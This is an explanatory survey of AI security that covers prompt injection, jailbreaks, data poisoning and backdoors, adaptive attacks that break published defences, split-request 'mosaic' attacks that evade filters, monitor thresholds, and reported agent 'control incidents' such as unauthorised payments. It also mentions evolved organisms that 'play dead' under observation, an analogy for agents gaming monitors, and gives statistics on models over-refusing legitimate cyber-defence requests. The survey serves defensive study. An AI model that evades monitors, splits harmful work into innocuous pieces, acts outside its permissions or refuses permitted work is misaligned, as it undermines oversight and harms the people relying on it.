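# Attack prevention, internal monitoring and interpretability in the security of AI systems

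## What do preventing, monitoring and understanding mean for an AI system?

AI security protects AI systems, and the people who depend on them, from manipulation and misuse. *Security-First AI* (Tallam, 2025) defines it narrowly as protecting data, models and computing pipelines from attackers, and treats harm that a system causes inadvertently as a matter of AI safety. This distinction is hard to maintain once a system can act as well as answer. If a company's assistant sends a confidential file to a stranger, the company needs to prevent further leaks whether or not an outsider tricked the assistant.

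The company can try to make attacks fail, watch the assistant while it works, and study how the assistant arrives at what it does. These three activities are easy to confuse because one piece of software can serve more than one of them.

### From tokens to actions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first turns each input token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, often dozens, and each layer recalculates the numbers for each token, taking into account the tokens before it. The numbers each layer computes are called activations. The model uses the last layer's activations to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software around the model picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The model's weights determine how each layer changes the numbers. There are often billions of weights,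 which are set during training and ordinarily stay fixed afterwards.

Whoever runs the model can record its activations, but a customer who only sends and receives text cannot. The model receives the operator's rules, the user's question and the web page that the user wants summarised as one sequence of tokens. The operator can label the parts, but nothing in the model's arithmetic guarantees that it will treat the page only as text to summarise, not as instructions to follow.

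An agent is a model with tools. In 2026, the US standards agency NIST (National Institute of Standards and Technology) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* together with two security agencies, the NSA (National Security Agency) and CISA (Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency). The guide defines an agent system as, typically, at least one generative model plus "scaffolding" software that gives it tools. Usually the model writes a request in an agreed format, and the software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input as more tokens. Recent documents from these agencies use "super intelligence", or SI, for what most people call AI, because a 2026 executive order requires it, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.

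A company assistant might read email from outside, search internal files and send messages. Each ability is ordinary, but together they let a stranger put text in front of a model that can access confidential material and send it out.

### Kinds of attack, and the case without an attacker

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is NIST's catalogue of attacks. It sorts them by the type of system, the stage of the system's life cycle at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge.

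The simplest kind of attack to picture is an altered input. Small changes to images have made classifiers mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs and made self-driving cars swerve into oncoming lanes. Much of the research on such attacks uses a simple formal version, in which the attacker may replace an input *x* with *x* + *δ* as long as the size of the change, ‖*δ*‖ₚ, stays below a small limit *ε*. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) warns against relying too heavily on this version, because real attackers are not bound by such a limit. For example, malware can get past a detector without resembling a harmless program.

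A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help it was trained or configured to refuse, and a universal jailbreak works on most questions in a domain. The attacker in a jailbreak is the user. In a prompt injection, the attacker is usually a third party who hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the user is often the victim. Vassilev and colleagues call this *indirect* prompt injection and use "prompt injection" more broadly. They divide its results into loss of availability, integrity and privacy. For example, the email assistant could stop working, misreport what a supplier wrote, or disclose the contracts.

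Other attackers act earlier, during training, when they can poison the data. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that if developers collect data from the open internet, a few crafted images, code snippets or sentences on a public platform may be enough. Poisoning can create a backdoor, which is planted behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Their example is a face-recognition lock that works properly except when someone wears a certain item of jewellery. The trigger may be so ordinary that the input looks normal. An attacker with access to the weights can also insert a backdoor directly. Many products derive from a few upstream models, so a backdoor in one of those models can spread widely.

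Vassilev and colleagues leave out failures that happen without an adversary. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition, which concentrates on attacks on agents and gives them their own index. Guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA covers cases without an attacker, in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions against the operator's policies or controls, meaning actions that neither the operator nor any adversary directed. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* distinguishes these "control incidents", where the AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, where the system or its information is the target. Its examples of control incidents include unauthorised payments and unauthorised messages to outside parties. The definition excludes actions that result from a prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor, because these count as instructed.

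TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by the co-founder of a security company, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 such incidents between July and October 2026, about half of which reached an outside party. The author's own tally exceeds 80 but is harder to assess.

### Three questions about one email

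Suppose the assistant receives an email with a request, in hidden text, to send the latest supplier contracts to a given address.

Attack prevention covers every measure meant to make that email fail. The developer can train the model on similar attacks so that it learns to disregard them. A filter can discard the email before the model processes it. The company can restrict permissions so that the assistant cannot write to outside addresses without a person's approval, or confine it to a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment with no access to anything valuable. Adversarial robustness is narrower. It is the degree to which the model itself keeps behaving correctly on inputs chosen to make it fail. A model with low robustness may still be safe from this particular email if its permissions are tight. The company tries to find out in advance whether the attack will fail through red-teaming,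 which means authorised attempts to break a system in order to measure its weaknesses, but with present-day models it can never be completely sure.

Run-time monitoring checks whether something is wrong now. A monitor can check the incoming email, the file searches, the outgoing message, or the chain of thought, which is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before it answers or acts. Inspecting only the output is the weakest form, because the reviewer sees just a polite note with a contract attached, which may be exactly what a colleague asked the assistant to send. Internal monitoring instead reads the model's activations, commonly through a probe, a small classifier that scores them for a property such as harmful content.

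If a monitor catches the message on its way out, the company still needs to know why the assistant wrote it. The model may have followed the hidden line, or a phrase in the email may have set off a backdoor. It is also possible that nobody planted anything and the model, given a loosely worded task, sent the supplier more than anyone had authorised. The outgoing message could be the same in all three cases, but the company would block the sender in the first, replace the model in the second, and rewrite the task and the permissions in the third. Applying the government definition of a control incident also requires some idea of the cause, since an investigator cannot otherwise call an action uninstructed.

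Interpretability is the attempt to answer that "why" by studying how a model's internal computation produces its behaviour. It is not always necessary, because an investigator who finds the hidden line in the mail log already has a likely cause without examining the model's internals. A backdoor, however, leaves no such line to find.

Prevention, monitoring and understanding overlap somewhat. A probe uses the same activations that an interpretability researcher studies, but it produces a score, and a score of 0.97 for "harmful" does not show how the harm came about. A monitor that automatically blocks an email it flags is also a form of prevention for that email. It helps to classify a safeguard by the question it helps answer rather than the technology it uses.

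### Where the three sit in security practice

Ordinary computer security has long worked with a similar division of labour. NIST (2024) sorts it into six functions in version 2.0 of its Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations of any size that extends explicitly to AI systems:

- *Govern*: set the strategy, the policy and people's responsibilities.
- *Identify*: understand the assets, the suppliers and the risks.
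- *Protect*: use safeguards, such as access control, that make harmful events less likely or less damaging.
- *Detect*: find and analyse possible attacks and compromises.
- *Respond*: act on an incident and contain it.
- *Recover*: restore what the incident damaged.

According to NIST, the functions Govern, Identify and Protect help to prevent and prepare for incidents, while Govern, Detect, Respond and Recover help to discover and manage them. An organisation should work on all six functions at once and have response and recovery ready before an incident happens. This is similar to defence in depth, which uses several safeguards so that the whole system does not fail if one of them does.

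Attack prevention fits under the protect function and run-time monitoring under detect, but interpretability doesn't belong to any single function. Before release, it could support identify by showing what a model can do and whether the model hides anything. After an alarm, it could support detect and respond, which both include analysis. A company that assigns staff and money by function could therefore easily leave no one responsible for interpretability. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) began to work out what the six functions require for AI in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, but it is a preliminary draft, and a November 2026 copy of NIST's page on the profile lists the comments on the draft as still under review.

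Participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 warned that the usual monitoring of networks, devices and user identities may miss prompt injection, changes in a model's behaviour and unauthorised actions by agents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. The email assistant, for example, logs in with its own valid account and sends the contracts through the company's mail server, so a network monitor may detect nothing unusual. The participants also wanted records of the system's reasoning. They added that investigators may not be able to reproduce an incident by running it again, because a model can produce different outputs under similar conditions.

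NIST's plans for new incident guidance separate attacks from unprompted failures. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, and a possible second part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm.

### Robustness and monitoring in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers have their own version of this division, which goes back to the research agenda that Hendrycks and colleagues set out in 2021. They separated robustness, which they described as withstanding hazards, from monitoring, or identifying them. Their other two headings were alignment, which concerns steering what a system aims at, and systemic safety, which concerns the setting in which people use it. Separating robustness from monitoring is useful because a team can get better at noticing failures that it can't yet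 prevent. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues judged that defences against adversaries were struggling to keep pace with attacks.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* uses "monitoring" to cover more than run-time monitoring. The term includes detecting anomalies during use, making a model's stated confidence and claims trustworthy, and searching a model for backdoors and unexpected capabilities before deployment. Some of that search would now be called interpretability. The paper bases part of its case for monitoring on nuclear power plants and aircraft carriers, whose operators need candidate explanations of how an anomaly arose as well as a warning that there is one.

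Monitoring can also reward systems for looking well behaved. Volkswagen built cars that got around emissions monitors, and in one experiment simple digital organisms evolved to "play dead" while under observation and behave differently afterwards. The organisms needed no malice to do this, only a process that scored concealment higher, and on this argument the same would be true of a future AI agent.

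### Counting a monitor's mistakes

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that a useful detector needs high recall and few false alarms, because people who receive too many alarms start ignoring them. Recall is the share of bad cases that a monitor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Most monitors produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which it triggers an alarm, so changing the threshold moves recall and the false positive rate in the same direction.

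Suppose the email assistant receives 10,000 harmless emails and 100 that carry hidden instructions. A monitor gives each email a score between 0 and 1. The figures are invented, but the pattern is general.

| Threshold | Bad emails flagged (of 100) | Harmless emails flagged (of 10,000) | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90 | 200 | 90% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 60 | 20 | 60% | 0.2% |

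At the lower threshold, the monitor misses only 10 attacks, but 200 of its 290 alarms are false, even though its false positive rate is just 2%. At the higher threshold, three in four alarms are genuine, but the monitor misses 40 attacks. The better threshold depends on what happens after an alarm. If an alarm merely sends the email to a second, more careful monitor, 200 false alarms do little harm. In this arrangement, called a cascade, a monitor that uses little compute checks everything and passes suspicious cases to one that uses more. If every alarm interrupts a member of staff, the company may well prefer the higher threshold and accept the missed attacks.

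Recall also depends on who is sending the bad emails. If the 100 attacks in the test came from people who didn't know about the monitor, the 90% figure measures recall only against such people. The monitor may catch a much smaller share of attacks from an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack against it. The results of any test of a preventive measure depend on the attacker in the same way.

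## How far can attacks be prevented?

Image classifiers show most clearly how far prevention can go, because researchers can specify exactly how an attacker may change an image. They can then train the classifier against the worst allowed change, and sometimes prove that no allowed change will fool it. Much less of this approach works for a model that reads email.

### Training against the worst small change

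Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights, *θ*, to make its average loss small. The loss *L*(*θ*, *x*, *y*) measures how wrong the model is about an input *x* whose correct label is *y*. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside this calculation. For every image, the attacker may add any change *δ* from a fixed set *S*, for example all changes that move no pixel by more than 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The developer then looks for weights that solve

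min over *θ* of E[ max over *δ* in *S* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

where E is the average over images and their labels. The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the change that makes the model most wrong about a given image. The outer minimisation is the training, which finds weights for which even that change does little damage. This is adversarial training. If a developer could get the whole expression down to almost zero, practically no attack in *S* would work, however the attacker had found it.

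Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the training program approximates it by following the loss uphill in small steps without leaving *S*. Mądry and colleagues repeated this search from 100,000 random starting points around the same image and reached nearly the same loss each time. They took this as evidence, though not proof, that other attacks of the same type would not reach a much higher loss. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes, their best network classified 46% of images correctly under the strongest attacks they tried, and they concluded that "secure neural networks are within reach".

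That was optimistic. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, runs a standard battery of four attacks on published defences. In a copy from April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 entry labels 93.68% of unaltered images correctly, and 73.71% when the attacks can change each pixel by at most 8 steps. An ordinary network scores 94.78% on unaltered images and 0% under attack, and the 2017 method scores 44.04% under attack. Defences have improved, but an attacker can still make the best entry mislabel about one in five of the images it would otherwise get right, with a change most people would hardly notice. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the best score under attack is 42.66%.

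Progress may also have stalled. The top CIFAR-10 entry, which needed 300 million additional synthetic images to train, dates from 2024. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust models in this category of the leaderboard and none is more recent, although that may be partly because people have stopped submitting. Four defences near the bottom, from 2019 and 2020, correctly label around 90% of normal images but at most 1.35% under attack.

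Even a perfect score would cover only the attacks in *S*. *Robustness of Machine Learning Systems*, an overview of defences by Brink, van Stijn and colleagues, points out that developers cannot know every adversarial example their model will face. They have to choose examples to represent attacks that nobody has seen.

### A guarantee with a radius

A leaderboard can show only that certain attacks failed, whereas randomised smoothing gives a proof of robustness. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) turn any classifier *f* into a smoothed classifier. The smoothed classifier runs *f* on many copies of an image, each with fresh random noise on every pixel, and returns the class *f* picks most often. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*.

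Suppose *f* picks the top class with probability at least *pA*, and every other class with probability at most *pB*. Then no change shorter than *R* can alter the smoothed classifier's answer, where

*R* = (*σ*/2)(Φ⁻¹(*pA*) − Φ⁻¹(*pB*))

The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel. Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point that has a share *p* of the area under a standard bell curve to its left.

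If *σ* = 0.5, *pA* = 0.9 and *pB* = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(*pA*) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(*pB*) is about −1.28, so *R* is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an *R* of 0.64 covers a change of about 163 steps out of 255 to a single pixel, or about 5 steps to each of a thousand pixels.

The classifier *f* gives the top class for 90% of the noisy copies around *x*. The guarantee holds because an attacker must shift the whole cloud of copies a minimum distance before that share falls to half. Cohen and colleagues show that the worst *f* compatible with the 90% figure has a flat boundary between the two classes, at right angles to the attacker's shift and 1.28 standard deviations from *x*. One standard deviation is 0.5, so the boundary is 0.64 away. Any shorter shift leaves the centre of the cloud, and therefore more than half of the copies, on the correct side. The argument assumes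 nothing about how *f* works, so *f* can be a neural network of any size.

There are costs. The user has to estimate *pA* and *pB* by sampling, so every answer takes many runs and every guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. More noise can give a larger radius, but it also makes the images harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues reported these results for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes:

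| Radius | Correct on unaltered images | Correct with a guarantee at this radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% |

They also proved that nobody can extend the guarantee beyond this radius without knowing more about *f* than the two probabilities. An attacker can easily exceed this radius by putting a sticker on a road sign.

### Why the guarantees do not carry over to text

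Both methods assume that a small change to the input doesn't change the correct answer. A photograph of a stop sign still shows a stop sign if every pixel changes slightly. Free text has no comparable measure of how small a change is. Adding "not" to an instruction changes one word and reverses what the model should do, while an attacker can completely reword a malicious request and still be asking for the same thing.

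Text also comes in whole tokens, so it isn't possible to add a little noise to a word. A researcher could add noise to the lists of numbers that represent the tokens, or count how many words differ between two texts, and prove that a model is robust to small changes measured in either way. But the proof would cover only attacks that stay close to some original text, which excludes a malicious email written from scratch.

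Searching for the worst case is also hard. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes the space of possible prompts as vast and discrete, with small changes in wording causing large and unpredictable shifts in behaviour. A developer applying the min-max formula to a chatbot would lack both a clear set *S* and a reliable way to find the worst case in it.

### Refusal training and its false alarms

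Developers train language models to resist attacks, but this training doesn't guarantee that they will. In refusal training, developers collect requests that the model should decline, including jailbreaks that worked on earlier models, and adjust the weights to make a refusal more likely. Some methods act on the model's internal representations instead of its answers, and some developers add separate filters around the model, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Because a model generalises from its training examples, it also declines many harmful requests that weren't among them, as well as some harmless ones.

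Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, describes a study by the AI company Scale that measured this second effect. The data are 2,390 real requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which students defend live systems against professional red teams. Everyone asking for help was therefore a defender. Models refused 12.2% of the requests outright, and the rate was highest for some of the most important work:

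| Task | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Refusals depended more on a request's wording than on its purpose. A refusal was 2.72 times more likely when a request contained terms such as "exploit" or "payload". Explaining that the work was authorised didn't help. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7% when the researchers removed such explanations from refused prompts.

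Campbell concludes that the models react to surface vocabulary. This seems right, but it's hard to see what else they could rely on, since an attacker can also type "I'm on the blue team". Campbell's better suggestion is that authorisation should come from the surrounding system rather than from a sentence in the prompt. A verified account, for instance, is much harder to fake.

The study's data included no attackers, so it gives a false positive rate for refusals but not their recall, the share of attackers they would have stopped. Still, it is hard to imagine a recall that would justify refusing almost half of all requests for help with securing a system. Prompt injection filters can also produce too many false positives. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) describes one such filter, PIGuard, whose developers released it with a set of harmless prompts full of typical injection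 words so that others could measure how often a filter wrongly flags such prompts.

### When the attacker knows the defence

These false alarms are harder to accept because the defences also fail to stop determined attackers. Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. None of the 12 defences was robust against adaptive attacks, some automated and some human, and most were broken more than 90% of the time.

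Two of the defences change only the prompt. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Attacks from a standard benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time against them, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. In a red-teaming competition, over 500 participants found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. Two kinds of automated attack succeeded 96% and 98% of the time against RPO, a defensive prompt optimised against jailbreaks.

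The attackers in this study had plenty of computing power, and each faced a single defence. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether a defence could fail, not how much effort it would take to defeat. A company might reasonably value a defence that turns a minute's work into a day's, since many attackers would give up. But Nasr and colleagues argue that nobody should call a defence secure if a day on a cluster of ordinary graphics processors is enough to break it.

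A suspected jailbreak can have consequences before anyone publishes a success rate. *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Moon, 2026) reported on 13 June that Anthropic had suspended its two new models to comply with a government order that cited national security. The newsletter aicentral gives the background in *Grounded*. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with classifiers that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably enforce a ban by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

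According to aicentral, the government believed that a jailbreak could get past Fable 5's classifiers, but its directive gave no specifics. This legal order was the immediate cause of the suspension, and the jailbreak was the concern behind it. Neither account shows that the jailbreak worked or what help it would have unlocked. That week, users also complained that Fable 5 refused innocuous prompts, so within four days people had criticised its safeguards for blocking both too much and too little.

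### Keeping instructions apart from data

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, a problem that security engineers have already solved. Many websites store data in a database that takes commands in a language called SQL. If a site pastes a visitor's text straight into a command, the visitor can type a command of their own. Engineers prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never executes the text.

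The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) does not expect a fix for prompt injection like the one for SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post from December 2025, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argues that the SQL fix depends on keeping instructions and data apart, which a language model doesn't do. David C thinks it very possible that developers will never fully eliminate prompt injection, and advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. Lists of forbidden phrases are a poor defence because attackers can reword an attack in endless ways.

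Developers can at least train a model to treat the user's request and untrusted material differently. *SecPO* (2026) describes the usual approach, in which the two reach the model in separately labelled messages. The developer plants simulated injections in the untrusted messages and trains the model to ignore those injections. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) finds that training models to prioritise trusted instructions reduces the risk without eliminating it, and notes that researchers have mostly tested such training on models that don't act as agents. StruQ and MetaSecAlign, which train models to resist injections, were among the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke.

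The NCSC's main advice is to assume that the model will sometimes follow the wrong instructions, and to limit the damage with ordinary, predictable software. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An email assistant reading a stranger's message would lose its access to the company's files, because the stranger has none. The hidden request for the supplier contracts would then fail even if the model followed it. If a company can't accept the remaining risk, David C suggests that the task may not suit a language model.

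A more elaborate design settles what the agent will do before it reads anything untrusted. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a version in which a trusted planner first turns the user's request into a fixed list of tool calls. The model then reads the emails or web pages, and separate software allows or denies every call it makes. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) is a similar design. It uses the trusted request to determine which steps should happen and where data may flow, and restricts what untrusted data can affect accordingly.

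Suppose the user asks the assistant to send them a summary of today's emails. The plan has three steps: read the inbox, write the summary, and send it to the user's address. A request for contracts hidden in an email can't add a search of the company's files or a second recipient to the plan. It could still make the summary false, because the model has to read the email to summarise it.

An agent that must plan every step in advance cannot complete some tasks. If the user says "do what the supplier asks in her last email", the agent cannot write the full plan until it has read the email. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) surveyed 41 defences and found that most cannot support tasks like this, where the right next step depends on what the agent has just read. Some defences allow such tasks only if a person steps in, which removes much of the benefit of using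 an agent. The survey also found that 33 of the 41 need extra computation, and 18 of those rely heavily on a second language model.

Prevention by design works best for narrow, predictable jobs. An assistant that only summarises email can have very few permissions with little loss of usefulness, whereas a general-purpose assistant is useful largely because it can respond to things nobody planned for.

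### Can a model notice an attack that it can't resist?

A model that cannot give the right answer under attack might still be able to detect the attack and decline to answer. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that, for small changes to an input, the difficulty of detecting an attack is closely linked to the difficulty of answering correctly despite it.

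A detector here is a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust on an image *x* at distance *ε* if it labels *x* correctly and either correctly labels or rejects each altered version within *ε*. According to the theorem, anyone with such a detector can build an ordinary classifier that is robust at distance *ε*/2 on at least as large a share of images as the detector is at *ε*.

The construction runs the detector on a possibly altered image *x̂*. If the detector returns a label, the construction uses that label. If the detector rejects *x̂*, the construction searches all images within *ε*/2 of *x̂* for one that the detector accepts, and uses the label of that image. If there is none, it guesses.

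To see why this works, suppose the attacker has moved *x* by at most *ε*/2 to get *x̂*.

- If the detector accepts *x̂*, its label is correct, because *x̂* is well within *ε* of *x*.
- If the detector rejects *x̂*, the search is bound to find something, because the original *x* is within *ε*/2 of *x̂* and the detector accepts it.
- The search may find some other image *x′* first. But *x′* is at most *ε*/2 from *x̂*, which is at most *ε*/2 from *x*, so *x′* is at most *ε* from *x*. The detector accepted it, so its label must be correct.

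By the same principle, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at *ε*/2 can be turned into a detector robust at *ε*, although this detector may reject more unaltered images.

The theorem is useful for checking implausible claims. Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors, and the results reported for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed. One detector reportedly had 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a distance of 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, but the best known classifier reached 30%. Another was said to withstand changes larger than the average distance between a handwritten digit and the nearest image of a different digit. Most of the 14 had been tested only against fixed attacks, the same weakness that Nasr and colleagues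 found four years later in defences for language models.

This result also applies to detectors that read the network's internal activations, at least for attacks of this kind. The network computes its activations from the input, so the detector is still a function of the input, and the proof applies to any such function.

The search in the second step of the theorem's construction is far too slow to run on a real network, so a practical detector could exist without a practical classifier. Tramèr doubts that this offers much hope, because robust classifiers seem to be limited by data rather than computing power, and the construction needs no extra data. This is a judgement about the evidence, not part of the proof. Detectors also have some advantage over classifiers against changes of the same size. Among defences with mathematical guarantees on CIFAR-10, a detector reached 37% for changes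 of up to 8 steps per pixel, against 33% for a classifier.

The proof also works only if distance is measured so that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Tramèr notes that the usual distance measure for adversarial patches, such as stickers, doesn't meet this condition. A jailbreak written from scratch has no original input to measure from, so the theorem doesn't establish whether a good detector is possible for most attacks on language models.

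Finally, the theorem concerns the worst possible input, and an attacker still has to find it. David C expects attackers will usually have to refine an injection over several attempts, and recommends logging the system's inputs, outputs and tool calls, because a run of failed calls may expose an attack before it succeeds.

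## What does inspecting outputs alone miss?

David C recommends logging inputs and tool calls as well as outputs, but many safeguards inspect only the outputs. This is convenient because the reviewer needs no access to the model and can use one filter on any supplier's product. Most harm also reaches people through some kind of output. There are four separate arguments that inspecting outputs alone isn't enough, and they differ a lot in how much evidence supports them and how easily a company can fix the problem.

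### An output's meaning depends on the input

If the email assistant writes "Yes, use the second one, but double the amount," the question could have been about printer paper or a poison, and a filter that reads only the answer can't tell which. An attacker can exploit this by getting a model to answer in coded language that makes sense only alongside the question.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, measured how much it helps to read the prompt and the answer together. Anthropic's previous system had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer, and the answer classifier never saw the prompt. The new exchange classifier reads the prompt first, then checks the answer against it while the model is still writing. Red-teamers attacked both systems, trying to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological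 and nuclear weapons. Language models graded the answers against checklists. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if more than five answers scored at least half as high as those of a model without safeguards.

| | Separate prompt and answer classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries | 1.9 | 0.9 |
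| Attacks that answered all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Time to find such an attack | 27 hours on average | 100 hours |

The rate fell by a factor of about 2.1 (the paper says 2.2), but this comparison is based on only fifteen vulnerabilities. If both systems had been equally easy to break, and every query equally likely to succeed, the exchange classifier would still have done at least this well about a quarter of the time.

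The systems also protected different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 in the old case and Claude Opus 4 in the new one, although Cunningham and colleagues think this matters little. The exchange classifier is a larger model than the old answer classifier, and the new system costs about 50% more to run, so some of the improvement may come from size rather than context. The old system also read every prompt, but separately from the answer. A filter that had no access to prompts would presumably do worse than either system.

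Coded answers also have drawbacks for the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues note that many disguises are readable without the prompt. They also gave Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult science questions under two attacks that split up the request and disguise the answer. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other, which makes the model less useful to an attacker who needs correct instructions for something dangerous. However, neither attack used a disguise that depends on the prompt, and the gap between the two suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less. Since a provider nearly always has the prompt, it makes sense to give it to the filter even if the exact benefit is uncertain.

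### Harmless parts can make a harmful whole

Reading each exchange in full doesn't help if every exchange is harmless on its own. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) analyses what a filter can achieve by sorting a model's outputs into permitted and forbidden texts.

They first consider coded answers from a model that can apply any reversible code a user describes, checked by a filter that doesn't know which code the user has in mind. They assume that a forbidden text remains forbidden in code if the recipient can decode it. For any permitted text *x* and any forbidden text *y*, some reversible code *g* turns *y* into *x*, and a user who knows *g* can get *y* back. The filter should therefore have blocked *x*. This holds for every *x*, so the only consistent policies are to block everything or to forbid nothing.

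The proof is valid, but its standard is very strict. A code designed specifically to turn a weather report into the recipe for a nerve agent has to contain the recipe, so an attacker who had the code would learn nothing from the model. Glukhov and colleagues accept that real attackers often don't know which outputs the filter permits and would need a general-purpose code. Encryption is one, but encrypted text looks like gibberish. A provider could refuse to output gibberish, though this would annoy a few legitimate users.

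Their other argument, which they call mosaic prompting, needs no codes. A harmful text *w* can often be written as

*w* = *S*(*e*₁, *e*₂, …, *e*ₙ)

where the *e*'s are harmless pieces and *S* is the structure that joins them. Ransomware, for example, can consist of functions that are each benign. If a user asks for each piece in a separate conversation, a filter that sees one conversation at a time cannot know about the others. Reading the prompts as well usually won't help, because a request for a harmless piece tends to look harmless too.

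Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the user has to know *S*. Any useful model can output every letter of the alphabet, but a user must already know the text to put the letters in the right order.

This limit looks weaker now than it did in 2023, because another model can supply the structure. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) gave difficult cybersecurity exercises to gpt-oss-120b, a model with public weights. It solved none of them alone, but it solved 37% to 40% when it could give small, ordinary-looking tasks to GPT-5.2, a stronger model that never saw the overall aim. The paper also cites a real campaign that Anthropic described in 2025, in which attackers used Anthropic's coding agent against thirty targets and split the work into innocent-looking tasks. Anthropic uncovered the campaign by piecing together evidence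 from separate sessions.

A monitor can do some of this piecing together automatically. When all the requests are in one conversation, it works fairly well. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, compared monitors on about 6,200 artificial conversations. In some, a user splits a harmful task into several requests, typically seven. In others, a tool returns a prompt injection. These are the recall figures for three of the monitors, with a false positive rate of at most 10%:

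| What the monitor reads and judges | Recall on split requests | Recall on prompt injections |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message only | 78.4% | 81.5% |
| The whole conversation, judging what the requests add up to | 95.6% | Could not meet the 10% limit |
| The whole conversation, judging the agent's latest action | 94.3% | 99.7% |

The monitor in the middle row fails on prompt injections because it flags conversations based on their text. The harmless conversations in that test contain the same injected text as the harmful ones, but the agent refuses to follow it. The monitor flags both kinds, and its false positive rate never fell below 63%.

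Timing is a weakness of all three. Pramod and colleagues wanted the first alarm to come after the agent had committed itself to something harmful but before it had achieved the attacker's goal. On split requests, the best of the three did this in only 43% of harmful conversations, mostly because the alarms came too early. A 10% false positive rate is also high. A single language model, Gemma 4, wrote all the agent's messages and simulated all the tools, so the results may not carry over to real traffic or to attackers trying to evade the monitor.

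Attacks are harder to detect when their requests are spread over several accounts. The monitor that Brown and colleagues built gives each request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests from other accounts. If a group's accumulated suspicion is high enough, a language model analyzes the related requests together to determine whether they belong to one attack. About 99% of traffic does not reach this slow step.

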